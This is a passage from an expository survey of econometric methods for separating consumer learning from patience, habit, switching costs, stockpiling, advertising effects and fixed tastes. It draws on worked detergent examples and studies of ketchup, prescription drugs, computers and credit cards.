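Another approach is to estimate people's tastes in a situation where today's choice has no effect on later ones, then hold those tastes fixed while estimating β elsewhere. Yao and colleagues (2012), in *Determining Consumers' Discount Rates with Field Studies*, did this for mobile-phone customers and estimated a weekly discount factor of 0.90. At that rate, utility a year away is worth 0.4% of utility today. Setting β at the conventional 0.995 instead lowered the price coefficient by 16%, making customers look less sensitive to price.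 Customers who gave little thought to the rest of the month might also produce such a low estimate, so the estimate may not measure patience alone.

Studies of stockpiling have usually assumed even more patience. According to the published version of *Identification and Estimation of Forward-Looking Behavior*, these studies set the weekly discount factor near 0.9995, which makes utility a year away worth 97% of utility today. They also assumed that storage costs rise smoothly with the amount in the cupboard. Any change in stock then affected current utility, so stock couldn't serve as an exclusion restriction. But in an earlier draft, Ching and Osborne (2017) argue that the amount left in a bottle usually has no effect on utility today, because a half-empty bottle takes up as much room as a full one, though it does affect how soon the household must buy again.

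All these methods assume that people discount each additional week by the same proportion. Many people also put extra weight on the present, which adds a second discount factor. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the analyst then needs at least two exclusion restrictions. Rawat and Rust note that researchers still often treat β as known.

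### Doctors who can wait for a sales visit

A simpler test is whether people put off experimenting when they will soon get information for free. A shopper who expects a free sample of B next week has less reason to buy a box today. *New Drug Diffusion When Forward-Looking Physicians Learn from Patient Feedback and Detailing* (Chintagunta, Goettler and Kim, 2012) applied this idea to doctors and a newly launched drug. Doctors can learn about the drug by prescribing it, which puts a patient at some risk, or by waiting for a visit from the maker's sales representative.

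As Ching and colleagues describe it, the test uses a logit model to predict whether doctors whom no sales representative has yet visited prescribe the drug, based partly on how many visits they will receive later. A myopic doctor should ignore future visits, so if doctors with more visits to come prescribe less now, that suggests they are waiting.

Ching and colleagues object that representatives may spend more time with doctors who are more sceptical of sales talk and need more persuading. These doctors would prescribe less now and receive more visits later even if none of them looked ahead. Prescriptions could also affect later visits, if representatives stop calling on doctors who already prescribe the drug. The test also uses the visits doctors actually received, although only the visits they expected could have made them wait. A company could avoid these problems by assigning visits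 at random and telling the doctors in advance.

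## Separating learning from habit, stockpiling, persuasion and fixed tastes

Whether or not shoppers look ahead, a learning model assumes that what they learn from one purchase affects the next. In the running example, half of the newcomers who buy B on their first trip buy it again on their second, compared with 38% of those who first buy A. Economists call any effect of past choices on present ones *state dependence*, and learning is only one possible cause. People may also have got used to B's smell, or find it a nuisance to change brands. The gap could even arise without state dependence, if the people who bought B first already liked it more.

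### Fixed tastes that look like learning

Suppose nobody learns. Half of all households lean towards B, and buy it 55% of the time on the first trip and 59% on the second. For the other half, the figures are 21% and 26%. B becomes slightly more popular in both groups, but no household's second choice depends on its first. Yet 50% of those who bought B on the first trip buy it on the second, compared with 38% of those who bought A, because most first-trip buyers of B come from the half that leans towards it. Learning produces the same figures, so an analyst who sees only two trips can't distinguish the two explanations, even with data on more households.

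With longer records, two types of household would no longer be enough, but Chamberlain (1984), in *Panel Data*, showed that some set of hidden types is always enough. In the crudest version, every possible purchase record has its own type, so a household that bought B, A and A was always going to do so. The types can also be less rigid, with each type's choices remaining partly random.

Even something that shifts purchases from outside, such as a coupon, cannot separate the effect of past purchases from differences in taste without further assumptions. If buying B last week makes people more likely to buy it this week, last week's coupon should still affect this week's sales. Chamberlain showed that hidden differences in taste can explain this pattern too. The analyst can number every possible coupon history and treat the number as the household's type. Given the type, last week's coupon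 adds no information about this week's purchase, so differences in taste could account for the whole effect. Chamberlain concluded that "a truly nonparametric test cannot exist", meaning a test that puts no restrictions on tastes or on how they affect choices.

This explanation requires tastes to vary with the coupons people receive. Keane considers a similar link between tastes and supermarket prices implausible, because one household's tastes are too small a part of demand to affect prices, and week-to-week price changes look random to shoppers. A firm could rule out this explanation for coupons by mailing them to households chosen at random.

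Even if tastes are unrelated to prices, an effect of past prices doesn't show that past purchases matter. Shoppers may compare today's price with the one they are used to, wait for another sale, or take a low price as a sign of poor quality. Shoppers may also be learning even when past prices seem to have no effect. Low prices encourage people to try a brand and become familiar with it, but sellers can charge more for an already familiar brand, and the two effects may cancel out.

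Analysts can still compare models that restrict how tastes vary. Keane did this in 1997 with 51 weeks of ketchup purchases by 1,150 households. In a model without lasting taste differences, having bought a brand last time raised its appeal as much as a 27-cent price cut, about 22.5% of the average price. Letting households differ in how much they liked each brand reduced this to 9 cents, and a much richer description of tastes reduced it to 5 cents, or 4%. On these assumptions, most repeat buying reflects taste, but earlier purchases have some effect.

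Such comparisons can be sensitive to the restrictions. When Chamberlain estimated how young children affect whether married women work, allowing for lasting differences between women made the estimated effect less negative in a probit model but more negative in a logit model. Assumptions about purchases before the data begin can matter too. In *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019) found that popular shortcuts for handling these purchases bias estimates of state dependence even in fairly long panels. They put the error at up to a factor of 2 to 2.5, which makes it harder to accept Keane's view that the problem is usually minor in scanner data.

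An event that forces people to change brands gives evidence that depends less on such assumptions. *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice* uses hurricanes. Before a storm, people buy so much bottled water that shops run out of some brands, and households take what is left. According to VoxEU's column on the study, brand loyalty fell sharply during those weeks but was unaffected afterwards. The researchers could not reject the hypothesis that past purchases have no effect on brand choice.

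If the households had been as wrong about other brands as the shopper in the running example is about B, one forced purchase would have cut their usual brand's share from 62% to 50% after the storm. So buyers of bottled water probably had little to learn about other brands. The result is less informative about markets where people know less. Also, a few unusual weeks may not be enough to break an old habit.

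### Whether the effect of the last purchase fades

Habit and learning should differ in how long they affect choices. Suppose habit adds 0.3 to the value of whichever brand a household bought last. A household that knows both brands then buys B 79% of the time after buying B and 67% after buying A. This 12-point gap is as large as the one learning produces among newcomers, but the gap from learning closes with experience. Without habit, a household that knows both brands buys B 73% of the time, whichever it bought last.

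Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, used this difference to test for learning. They had already found that people tend to buy the same brand again even after flexible controls for taste differences, and that taste shocks lasting from one trip to the next did not explain it. As Ching and colleagues describe the test, Dubé and colleagues then estimated a choice model for margarine and frozen orange juice in which past purchases add the following to a brand's value:

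a·L + b·N + c·L·N

Here L is 1 if the household bought the brand last time and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of times it has used the brand. The effect of the last purchase is therefore a + c·N. If learning causes this effect, c should be negative, because the effect should shrink as the household gains experience. The estimate of c was close to zero, and Dubé and colleagues took this as evidence against learning.

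Ching and colleagues object that the formula has the wrong shape for learning. In the formula, the fiftieth use of a brand adds as much to its value as the second. When consumers learn, later uses add less. In the running example, the first box of B raises perceived quality by 0.5 on average, the fifth by 0.07 and the eleventh by 0.02. A straight line fitted mostly to households on the flat part of the learning curve may fit the steep part poorly.

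They also argue that learning doesn't determine the sign of c, because a purchase can lower a shopper's opinion as well as raise it. About one newcomer in seven gets a first box of B that scores below 0.5 and thinks less of B afterwards. If newcomers' expectations were right on average, good and bad surprises would balance, and the last purchase might have no average effect that could fade.

Both objections are sound, so an estimate of c near zero cannot rule out learning. Purchase histories are also incomplete. A household with two recorded purchases of a margarine may have eaten it for twenty years, and such errors in measured experience would help to hide any fading.

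But the objections do not explain why the last purchase still matters to households with long experience. In the standard learning model, it shouldn't matter once the analyst controls for their tastes. Ching and colleagues acknowledge that state dependence may have other causes too, and that recent purchases could stay important in a learning model where people forget. Learning of the kind Erdem and Keane modelled is therefore probably at most part of the explanation for repeat purchases of margarine and orange juice, and few adults can have much left to learn about either product.

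### Learning and switching costs in one model

Erdem and Keane's detergent model left out habit, so their estimates of learning may include effects that habit produced. In *Consumer Learning, Switching Costs, and Heterogeneity*, Osborne (2007) estimated a model of forward-looking detergent buyers that includes both. Buyers in this model learn how much they like a new product, and they may also prefer either to stay with the brand they bought last or to switch.

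Three new detergents came onto the market during the study, which helped to separate the two effects. A buyer keeps what they learned from a first purchase, whereas a switching cost favors only the brand bought last. In the running example, households that tried B once and then went back to A choose B for their next purchase about 47% of the time, compared with 38% for households that have never tried it. If switching costs were the only link between purchases, the two groups would buy B equally often, since both bought A last. Long after a launch there is little left to learn, so any remaining effect of the last purchase must come from something else.

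Prices can confuse this comparison, because firms often launch a product at a low price and then raise it. Households that care most about price buy early and stop when the price rises, which looks as if they tried the product and were disappointed. Osborne therefore allowed households to differ in how much they care about price, as well as in their tastes and switching costs.

The estimates suggest that both learning and switching costs matter. Buyers had similar expectations of the new detergents but formed very different opinions after using them. In simulations, the new products' market shares were 24% to 58% higher when buyers knew from the start how much they would like them. Removing switching costs raised the shares by 12% to 23%. When Osborne left switching costs out of the model, the estimated effect of full information fell to between 10% and 34%, because the restricted model implied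 that buyers differed much more in how much they expected to like the new products, and so had less to learn.

Leaving out learning also distorts *cross-price elasticities*, which measure how much one brand's sales rise when another brand's price goes up by 1%. Competition authorities use them to judge whether a merger would let firms raise prices. Ching and colleagues report that in Osborne's 2011 paper, a model without learning underestimated these elasticities by up to 45%. The 2007 draft had put the error at up to 90% for pairs of new and established products. Such underestimates make products look like weaker competitors than they are, so an authority could approve a merger it should have blocked.

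Osborne measured switching costs by adding a term for the last purchase to the value of each brand. The data can identify this term because, in the standard learning model, only the number of past uses matters, not the order. Ching and colleagues are sceptical of this method because the term also captures anything else that makes the last purchase matter more than earlier ones, including habit, stocks at home and departures from Bayesian learning. Suppose shoppers forget, and so grow less sure about a brand the longer they go without using it. A cautious shopper would then favour the brand used most recently, and the estimates would show a switching cost even though nothing makes it hard to switch.

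This criticism matters more for predicting what would change people's behaviour than for predicting sales at prices like those in the data. If forgetting is the cause, a reminder of what B is like could win back former buyers, but it would not make switching less of a nuisance.

Estimates of switching costs can also depend on how often researchers assume people reconsider their choices. Ching and colleagues describe a study by Goettler and Clay (2011) of customers who never changed their price plan. If these customers reconsidered their plan every period, only a switching cost of $208 a month could explain their behaviour. Grubb and Osborne (2012) offer the simpler explanation that people don't think about their plan every period because that takes time and effort.

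Learning is easier to separate from inertia when information arrives at moments the customer doesn't choose. Car insurance customers find out how good a company's service is when they make a claim after an accident. If they leave soon afterwards, they may well have had a bad experience. Ching and colleagues consider the market well suited to studying learning for this reason, and cite work on it by Israel (2005). Osborne points out that Israel's model still cannot show whether customers who stay for years are locked in or prefer the company.

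### Stockpiling ketchup

Stockpiling seems easier to distinguish from learning than habit does. A shopper who stocks up when prices are low has no particular reason to stick to one brand, so a stockpiling model can explain loyalty only through differences in taste, whereas a learning model can also explain it through people's caution about unfamiliar brands. But once the learning model includes taste differences too, the two models make very similar predictions.

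In *A Dynamic Model of Brand Choice*, Erdem, Keane and Sun (2008) fitted a learning model in which price signals quality. They used essentially the same ketchup purchases to which Erdem, Imai and Keane (2003) had fitted a stockpiling model. Ching and colleagues report that the two models fit about equally well. Both imply that most of the extra sales from a temporary price cut do not come from rival brands. Keane reports that, in the two studies, 20% to 30% of the extra sales come out of the brand's own future sales. Of the rest, 70% to 80% come from people who would not otherwise have bought ketchup, and 20% to 30% from people who would have bought another brand.

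Both models also predict that frequent deals make people less willing to pay the regular price. In the learning model, shoppers see the low prices and conclude that the brand is worse than they thought. In the stockpiling model, their opinion of the brand doesn't change, but they expect another deal soon. Either model can explain why today's sales depend on how the price compares with its past average. People also wait longer to buy again after a deal, which researchers sometimes cite as evidence of stockpiling. Erdem and colleagues argue that learning could also produce this delay, if the deal lowers people's opinion of the brand and they can choose to buy nothing.

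The purchases therefore don't show whether Heinz's regular customers now think less of Heinz or are just waiting for the next sale. The natural way to find out would be to fit a single model with both learning and stockpiling, but the household's planning problem would have to include beliefs about every brand, stocks of every brand, and current and past prices. Ching and colleagues considered this computationally infeasible when they wrote their survey.

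Erdem, Katz and Sun (2010) used a simpler test, based on the fact that people who know a brand well have less need to judge it by its price. If price works as a signal of quality, a brand's average past price should matter less to experienced buyers, but if people time their purchases to restock cheaply, past prices should still matter to them. They found evidence of both mechanisms for ketchup and diapers. Like the test by Dubé and colleagues, however, theirs relies on how experience interacts with another variable in a simple choice model, and could mislead in the same way if the model has the wrong functional form. The diaper study by Ching, Erdem and Keane (2014), which allowed for both mechanisms, suggested that learning mattered much more than stockpiling.

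### Advertising that informs and advertising that persuades

Advertising can change what people believe about a product or how much they like it. Economists call the first effect *informative* and the second *persuasive*. If someone starts buying a product after seeing an advertisement for it, the purchase alone doesn't show which effect the advertisement had. An analyst who wants to infer lasting preferences needs to know, because information doesn't change the shopper's tastes.

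Ackerberg (2003) separated the informative effect of advertising from its persuasive effect by comparing people who had tried a new yogurt with people who had not. Information should matter less to people who already know the product, so the method attributes any effect of advertising on experienced buyers to persuasion. Ching and colleagues trace the idea to Leffler's 1981 study of prescription drugs.

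In the running example, four advertisements carry as much information as one box of B. If they average 2, they raise a newcomer's chance of buying B from 38% to 50%. For someone who has used ten boxes, the chance rises only from 67.9% to 68.3%. If the advertisements instead carry no information but make B 0.5 more enjoyable, the newcomer's chance again rises from 38% to 50%, but the experienced buyer's rises from 68% to 78%. Only the experienced buyer's response therefore distinguishes the two cases.

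In Ackerberg's model, people learn from how heavily a firm advertises rather than from what the advertisements say. Heavy advertising can signal quality if only the makers of good products can afford it. Ackerberg used scanner data and found that advertising had a strong positive informative effect and no significant persuasive effect.

The method assumes that persuasion doesn't wear off as people gain experience. If an attractive image sways only those who have never tasted the yogurt, persuasion will look like information. Ackerberg also assumed that people learn everything about how well the product suits them from a single trial. If they need several trials, they still have more to learn after the first. In the running example, a shopper who has used one box that scored 2 buys B 50% of the time, and four informative advertisements raise this to 56%. An analyst who thought one box was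 enough would mistake the increase for persuasion. Since Ackerberg found no significant persuasion, this second assumption is less worrying than the first.

Ching and Ishihara (2012) separate information from persuasion without comparing newcomers with experienced buyers. They studied drugs that contain the same chemical but are sold under different brand names. They argue that information about what the chemical does should help every brand that contains it, while persuasion should help only the advertised brand. This distinction works for information about the chemical, but an advertisement may also tell doctors something about the brand itself, such as that it exists.

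People can also learn from an advertisement that a product is not for them. Erdem and colleagues cite a study by Anand and Shachar (2002) in which seeing more advertisements reduced some consumers' demand for certain brands. We would not expect persuasion or a signal based on advertising volume to reduce demand, so those consumers were probably responding to the information in the advertisements.

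## Adding data on beliefs, signals and outcomes

Analysts often can't tell from purchases alone whether someone bought a product because of an advertisement, a good first experience with it, or a long-standing taste. Some researchers therefore also ask people what they believe, find out what information they received, or measure how their earlier choices turned out.

### Asking people what they expect

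Economists usually assume what people believe and then infer their preferences from their choices. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argues that economists should instead ask people to state their beliefs as probabilities. One of his examples is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to share a sum of money with another player, who can accept the offer or reject it, in which case both get nothing. Proposers often offer half. Experimental economists have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness, but a selfish proposer would also offer half if they thought the other player would probably reject less.

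The table applies Manski's formulas to a sum of $10. Each row stands for a different belief about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. The last two columns give the best offer for a proposer who wants only money and for one who cares equally about both players' payoffs.

| Believed chance that the other player accepts $4 | Wants only money | Cares about both payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $2.50 | $5.00 |
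| 67% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 40% | $5.00 | $6.67 |

Four of the six kinds of proposer offer $5. If the experimenter asks a proposer how likely the other player is to accept $4, the answer shows which row the proposer belongs to. In the first and third rows, the offer then reveals what the proposer wants, but in the second row both kinds of proposer make the same offer. So belief data can reveal a preference only if people who share the belief but want different things would choose differently.

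A wrong assumption about people's beliefs can make them seem not to care about something that matters to them. Manski shows that if students ignore their own ability when judging how much schooling will raise their earnings, a researcher who assumes they consider it may conclude that they don't care about earnings. Researchers also can't safely assume that students judge the returns to schooling correctly, since labour economists study the same question and still disagree about it.

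Something similar can happen with detergent. Suppose shoppers care only about how many of ten test stains a detergent removes, and each stain removed is worth 0.25 to them. Brand A removes four and is worth 1. Brand B removes eight and is worth 2, but newcomers expect it to remove only two, so they buy A 62% of the time. An analyst who assumes they know how both brands perform has to conclude that they prefer detergents that remove fewer stains. If the analyst instead asks them what they expect, they say that A will remove two more stains than B. The log odds of buying A are 0.5, and dividing by two stains gives the correct value of 0.25 per stain. With a laboratory test of B, the analyst can also predict that informed shoppers will buy B 73% of the time.

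This works because the belief is about something the analyst can check. If newcomers had said only how much they expected to like B, their answers would have explained the 62% without showing that B was really worth 2 to them. The method is sensitive to errors in the answers. If newcomers said they expected B to remove three stains when they expected two, the estimated value of a stain would double, and the analyst would predict a share of 88% for B among informed shoppers.

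### Two reasons to put off buying a computer

Erdem, Keane and colleagues (2005), in *Learning About Computers*, used belief data to separate two possible reasons for delaying a computer purchase, waiting for prices to fall and waiting for more information about the two types of computer, IBM-compatible and Apple. They followed 281 Americans who planned to buy a home computer, surveying them about every seven weeks from October 1995 to June 1996 or until they bought one. During the study 98 people bought a computer and 81 dropped out. The longer people had been in the market, the more likely they were to buy. With purchase data alone, an analyst could explain almost any delay by assuming that people expected prices to fall fast enough, or that they were unsure enough about quality.

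The surveys asked respondents to rate each type of computer and to give the current price of the model they were considering, its price six months earlier and their forecast for six months ahead. The forecasts showed how fast people expected prices to fall, and the ratings showed whether they were changing their minds about quality.

On average, people expected prices to fall by about 16% a year, close to the actual 15%. They also expected smaller falls after an unusually large one, which made a temporary price cut more attractive. In the model's simulations, cutting prices by 20% for one period raised the share of people buying in that period from 7.0% to 11.7%, but only to 10.2% if their expectations of later price changes stayed the same. The price elasticity was therefore 3.4 when expectations changed and 2.3 when they didn't, so an analyst who ignored expectations could easily misjudge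 how much buyers care about price.

The ratings helped show how much people learned from each source of information. If people's ratings change a lot after they visit a shop, they must think shop visits are informative. The estimates imply that one visit removed about half of a person's initial perception variance for Apple computers, compared with about 30% for word of mouth and 16% for advertisements or articles. Purchases alone would have revealed little about Apple, because only five of the 98 buyers bought an Apple.

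However, the survey answers were noisy. The error in reported price changes had a standard deviation of about 9%, while people expected prices to fall by only about 2.5% over two months. The surveys also asked for a single forecast but not how sure people were of it, so Erdem and colleagues had to assume a distribution around each forecast. They doubt that any practical survey could remove the need for such assumptions. For the ratings, they made no separate allowance for careless answers, so they could have counted a change of mood between surveys as learning. They also can't use their model to distinguish an accurate source from one that people trust too much.

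### Opinions formed before the data begin

Survey answers can also show what people already thought of the brands when a purchase panel began. Shin, Misra and Horsky (2012), in *Disentangling Preferences and Learning in Brand Choice Models*, combined a survey of brand preferences with scanner data for the same consumers. They found that without the survey answers, a Bayesian learning model "vastly overstated" how much people learned about packaged goods. Adding them greatly weakened the evidence of learning in the sample as a whole and changed which individuals seemed to have learned.

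This is the initial-conditions problem again. If a model assumes that every household starts with the same opinion, existing differences between households can look like rapid learning. Estimates of learning based on scanner data alone, including those for detergent, may therefore be too high. A survey at the start of the panel gives the model the right starting points.

An earlier study, *Observed and Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity in Brand-Choice Models* (Horsky, Misra and Nelson, 2006), also combined a survey with scanner data. It found that the usual model understates how much brand preferences matter and overstates loyalty and price sensitivity. The survey answers explained choices better than the hidden taste differences that such models usually estimate.

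But a stated preference may reflect past learning as well as lasting taste. A household may say it likes B because it used ten boxes before the panel began. Shin and colleagues' result therefore shows that people learned less during the panel than the usual model implies, but it doesn't show that they were born with their preferences. If people take the survey after they start buying in the panel, their answers will also include some of what they learned during it, and the model will understate that learning.

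A rating also would not distinguish a shopper who knows that B is worth only 0.5 to them from one who wrongly expects it to be, since both would give B the same score. The analyst would need to ask how sure each shopper is as well, because only the second has something left to learn.

### Rounding, guessing and misreporting

Many economists now use stated expectations to estimate structural models. Koşar and O'Dea (2022), in *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models*, review this work and describe several cases in which such data changed the conclusion. In one, Wang (2014) studied smokers, who underestimate how much smoking shortens their lives. An analyst who assumes that smokers know the risk would infer that they are very impatient. Wang instead used the smokers' own survival expectations and estimated that they were substantially more patient than this assumption implies.

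Another case is a 2020 study by Kapor and co-authors of how an American district assigns children to schools. Under the existing system, parents could gain by listing schools strategically, but many misjudged their children's chances of admission. When the researchers used parents' stated beliefs, their model predicted that families would be better off under a system that didn't reward strategy, whereas assuming that parents knew the chances would have led to the opposite conclusion.

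Sometimes the extra data only make estimates more precise. Van der Klaauw (2012) studied the decision to become a teacher and added data on the jobs young people expected to have at 30. Koşar and O'Dea report that the estimates hardly changed but their standard errors shrank. This is reassuring, because the expectations were consistent with the estimates from choices alone.

A survey answer may not correspond to anything in the model. One German survey asks migrants how long they want to stay in the country, and researchers have treated the answer as a median. The choice can matter a lot. For a migrant with a 60% chance of leaving after two years and a 40% chance of staying for forty, the median is two years and the mean is about seventeen.

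Probabilities are easier to match to a model, but many people answer 0%, 50% or 100%. Some are rounding, and some who answer 50% may not know. If a shopper with a 38% chance of buying B says 50%, the analyst will conclude that they think the brands are equally good. If the shopper says 0%, the log of the odds is infinite, and no finite difference in value can explain the answer. Researchers have developed ways to allow for such answers, but these require assumptions about why people give them.

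People may also give inconsistent answers to different questions about the same belief. In *Consumer Misinformation and the Brand Premium*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and Sanders (2018) ran blind taste tests in shops, comparing a retailer's own-label foods with leading national brands. Shoppers said they had very high expectations of the own-label products' quality, but thought they would be fairly unlikely to choose them in a blind test. An overwhelming majority then chose them. An analyst who relied on the stated quality ratings would have missed the shoppers' pessimism, which appeared only in their predictions of their own choices.

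Even an accurate survey answer describes only what someone believes now. Koşar and O'Dea warn that an analyst who predicts the effects of a new policy without modeling how beliefs form is assuming that beliefs will stay the same. A survey could show that newcomers expect B to be worth 0.5, but not what they would expect after reading a new label.

### Finding out what people were told

When analysts know what information people received, they don't need to average over every signal a household might have had. For example, if a household buys a box of B that scored 3.41 and then buys A twice, the analyst has reason to suspect that the household dislikes something about B that the score doesn't measure.

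Medicine offers the best examples, because journals publish the results of drug trials. Ching and colleagues describe work by Ching and Ishihara (2010) that used trial results to measure what doctors could have learned about a drug. Visits from sales representatives become more effective after a favourable trial. The standard learning model can't explain this, because it implies that each additional message has less effect than the last. In Ching and Ishihara's model, representatives tell doctors about the latest evidence, so their visits matter more when the news is good. Other researchers studied news coverage and found that patients became more likely to take anti-cholesterol drugs after learning that the drugs can reduce the risk of heart disease.

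However, shoppers don't always read published information. Suppose a report on B gives readers as much information as one box that scores 2, raising B's perceived quality from 0.5 to 1.0 among those who read it. If only half of shoppers read it, average perceived quality rises by 0.25. An analyst who assumes everyone read the report will conclude that its signal variance is about 5, rather than the true value of 2.

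Patient diaries come closer to what each person experienced. Chintagunta and co-authors used them in a 2009 study of how doctors prescribed a new class of painkillers. Ching and colleagues point out that the diaries record results in separate categories, while the study treated those results as points on a continuous scale. The analyst also has to decide how much each entry should affect a doctor's opinion. In another drug study, researchers used people's stated reasons for switching to separate learning about side effects from learning about effectiveness, and found that sales visits reduced uncertainty about effectiveness more than uncertainty about side effects.

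Knowing who received no signals can help. Mehta, Chen and Narasimhan (2008) studied whether advertising changes how people judge their own experience of a product. As Ching and colleagues explain, their data included consumers who saw hardly any television commercials. These consumers' choices showed how good the brands seemed without advertising, and the researchers measured advertising's influence by comparing other consumers with them. This comparison would mislead if people who watch little television also have different tastes.

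### Measuring how earlier choices turned out

Sometimes the result of a choice is itself the signal, as when a worker learns about their ability from their wages. The theorem by Bunting and colleagues shows what an analyst can infer from a record of choices and numerical outcomes. In simplified notation, the outcome of a choice is

outcome = effect of observed characteristics + a·K + b·U + e

K is a lasting trait that the person knows about but the analyst cannot see. U is a lasting trait that the person has not yet discovered, and e is a temporary shock, such as a lucky month. The weights a and b can differ between jobs and over time, because the same ability may matter more in one job than in another.

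The key assumption is that U affects choices only through past outcomes. Two workers with the same K, observed characteristics and history of jobs and wages must be equally likely to choose each job, even if one would turn out to be much better at it. The assumption allows workers to be Bayesian, overconfident or influenced only by their last wage, but it fails if they learn from something the analyst can't see, such as praise from a manager.

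The assumption helps because people who get bad results tend to leave, so the outcomes of those who stay are not typical. Suppose a hundred households try B, which suits some better than others. Half get a first box that scores 3.5, and 80% of them buy B again. The other half get one that scores 0.5, and 20% of them buy again. If every household bought a second box, those boxes would score 2.5 on average in the first group and 1.5 in the second, or 2.0 overall. But forty of the fifty households that do buy again are from the first group, so the average score observed for second boxes is 2.3.

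The analyst can correct this by dividing each household's weight by its chance of buying again. The forty and the ten then each count as fifty, and the average is 2.0. This works because, within each group, the households that buy again are no different from those that leave. If some households already knew from the smell that B suited them, they would be more likely to stay after a bad box, and the ten would no longer represent their group.

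In that case K matters, and the analyst needs another assumption. Bunting and colleagues assume that U and e are normally distributed. Among people with the same history and current choice, the outcomes of those who share a value of K then form a bell curve, and the outcomes of the whole group are a mixture of such curves. Bruni and Koch showed in 1985 that an analyst can separate the curves if K has a limited range, so the analyst can infer how much people knew from the shape of the mixture. But this inference depends heavily on the assumed shape of the shocks. If wages are skewed because a few workers get large bonuses by luck, the analyst may mistake the skew for private knowledge.

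An independent measure of K can replace the assumption of normality. Some American surveys, for example, include scores from a military aptitude test. With enough such measures, the analyst can recover K without assuming any particular distribution for U or e.

The analyst can separate U from e because U lasts. After adjusting for K, observed characteristics and who stays, two outcomes for the same person have a correlation of one third if U has a variance of 1, e has a variance of 2, and both weights are 1. The theorem requires three periods of data for one undiscovered trait and two more for each additional trait. Economists can then calculate how much of the variation in lifetime earnings people could have foreseen when they chose a career.

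The theorem doesn't show how people form their beliefs. The variance of U measures how much people actually differ, and this equals each person's initial uncertainty only if their beliefs are correct. To infer what people believe and want from the estimated choices, the analyst still has to assume an updating rule or measure beliefs directly.

Purchase panels rarely contain such outcomes. How well a wash went is also harder to record than a wage, because it may depend on what the household cares about. Online reviews are a poor substitute because only some buyers write them, and a star rating may reflect what the buyer had expected as well as how the product performed.

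Clinical trials do measure outcomes. Ching and colleagues describe a study by Chan and Hamilton (2006) of HIV patients who learned about their treatment during a trial and could drop out. The trial measured the strength of their immune systems, but patients also cared about side effects, so they could prefer a treatment that did less for their immune systems. An analyst who saw only the immune measurements would miss the side effects that patients were also learning from, and the key assumption would fail.

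### Inferring beliefs from a known reward

All of these methods use extra data to work out what people want. An analyst who already knows what people want can instead infer their beliefs from their choices, as in the tennis-serve study mentioned earlier (Anderson et al., 2025).

Suppose a player facing a particular opponent serves to the left 62% of the time and to the right 38%, so the log odds are about 0.5. If the choice precision λ is 10 and winning is worth 1, the player must believe that serving left raises the chance of winning the game by about 5 percentage points. If λ is 5, the difference is about 10 points. The analyst therefore needs to know λ, or restrict the form beliefs can take, to infer the belief. The analyst can then compare the belief with how often each serve leads to a win.

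This is more convincing in tennis than in shopping, because the rules define winning and professionals have strong reasons to want to win. But a player with a sore shoulder may choose the easier serve, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the player believes it wins more often.

Even when the reward is known, a choice may fit more than one belief. In Manski's version of the ultimatum game, a proposer who wants only money offers $5 whether they think the other player has a 67% or a 40% chance of accepting $4.

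## Checking the assumed learning rule against behaviour

Most learning models assume that people are Bayesians who forget nothing. If shoppers forget, or trust their own experience too little, an analyst using such a model may mistake poor learning for indifference to quality.

Suppose a household has used brand B for years, and every box has matched B's true quality of 2. The household forgets, so each new box cuts the weight of all the earlier ones by 20%. The weights add up to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ..., which approaches 5, while the household's original expectation of 0.5 keeps its full weight. The household therefore behaves as if it had used only five boxes. It perceives B's quality as 1.57 and, if it is myopic, buys B 64% of the time.

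An analyst who assumes perfect memory thinks this household knows that B is worth 2. If a laboratory has measured B's quality as 2 and A's as 1, the analyst will infer from the log odds of 0.57 that the household puts a weight of 0.57 on quality, when the true weight is 1. More years of purchases won't correct the estimate, because the household never has more than five boxes' worth of knowledge.

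Under-reaction can have a similar effect. A household that remembers everything but gives each box half the weight it should also perceives B's quality as 1.57 after ten boxes, where a Bayesian would perceive 1.75. An analyst who has measured how much boxes vary, and assumes Bayesian updating, would estimate the weight on quality at 0.76. If the analyst instead estimates the variance of the signals from purchases, the weight on quality comes out correct but B looks twice as variable as it is, because halving a signal's weight has the same effect as doubling its variance. So measuring the signals directly, which helps in other ways, makes it more important to get the learning rule right.

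Imperfect memory can also look like random taste. *Learning, Limited Memory, and Stochastic Choice* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2024) studies people who base each decision on a random handful of past experiences, and shows that in the long run they make the same kind of random choices that a random-utility model predicts. Suppose a shopper has no taste shocks, recalls one past box of B at each purchase, and updates on that box alone. B looks better than A only if that box scored more than 2, so the shopper buys B half the time. A shopper who recalls four boxes buys B 86% of the time. An analyst using a logit model would conclude that the second shopper likes B more, although the two differ only in memory.

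### Forgetting and vivid experiences

Mehta, Rajiv and Srinivasan (*Role of Forgetting in Memory-Based Choice Decisions*, 2004) built forgetting into a model of frequently purchased brands. Shoppers recall their earlier opinions with noise, and they forget more as time passes, though at a slowing rate. Ching and colleagues explain that Mehta and colleagues had to assume shoppers were myopic, because planning becomes too hard to compute once the timing of signals matters. The analyst therefore has to choose between modelling forgetting and modelling planning.

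Ching and colleagues also describe evidence of forgetting outside supermarkets, from a study by Agarwal and co-authors (2013) of four million monthly credit-card statements. Paying a fee one month reduced fee payments by 40% the next, but what borrowers had learned faded by at least 10% a month, which would leave no more than 28% of it after a year. Higher-income borrowers learned twice as fast and forgot half as fast. An analyst who assumed that everyone remembers equally well could conclude that poorer borrowers mind fees less.

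A 2014 study found that purchases of flood insurance jump in the year after a large regional flood and then decline steadily to their old level. If people knew the local history and remembered it, one more flood should change their estimate of the risk only a little, and the change should last. Ching and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with people forgetting earlier floods, but also with people never having known about them. To an analyst who assumed that beliefs stayed fixed, the whole region would seem to have become more cautious and then gradually lost interest in safety.

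Sometimes researchers can't tell whether experience has changed beliefs or tastes. Malmendier and Nagel (2011) found that people who have lived through high stock-market returns are more willing to take financial risks, and that recent returns matter more than distant ones. They did not establish whether these people expect higher returns or mind risk less.

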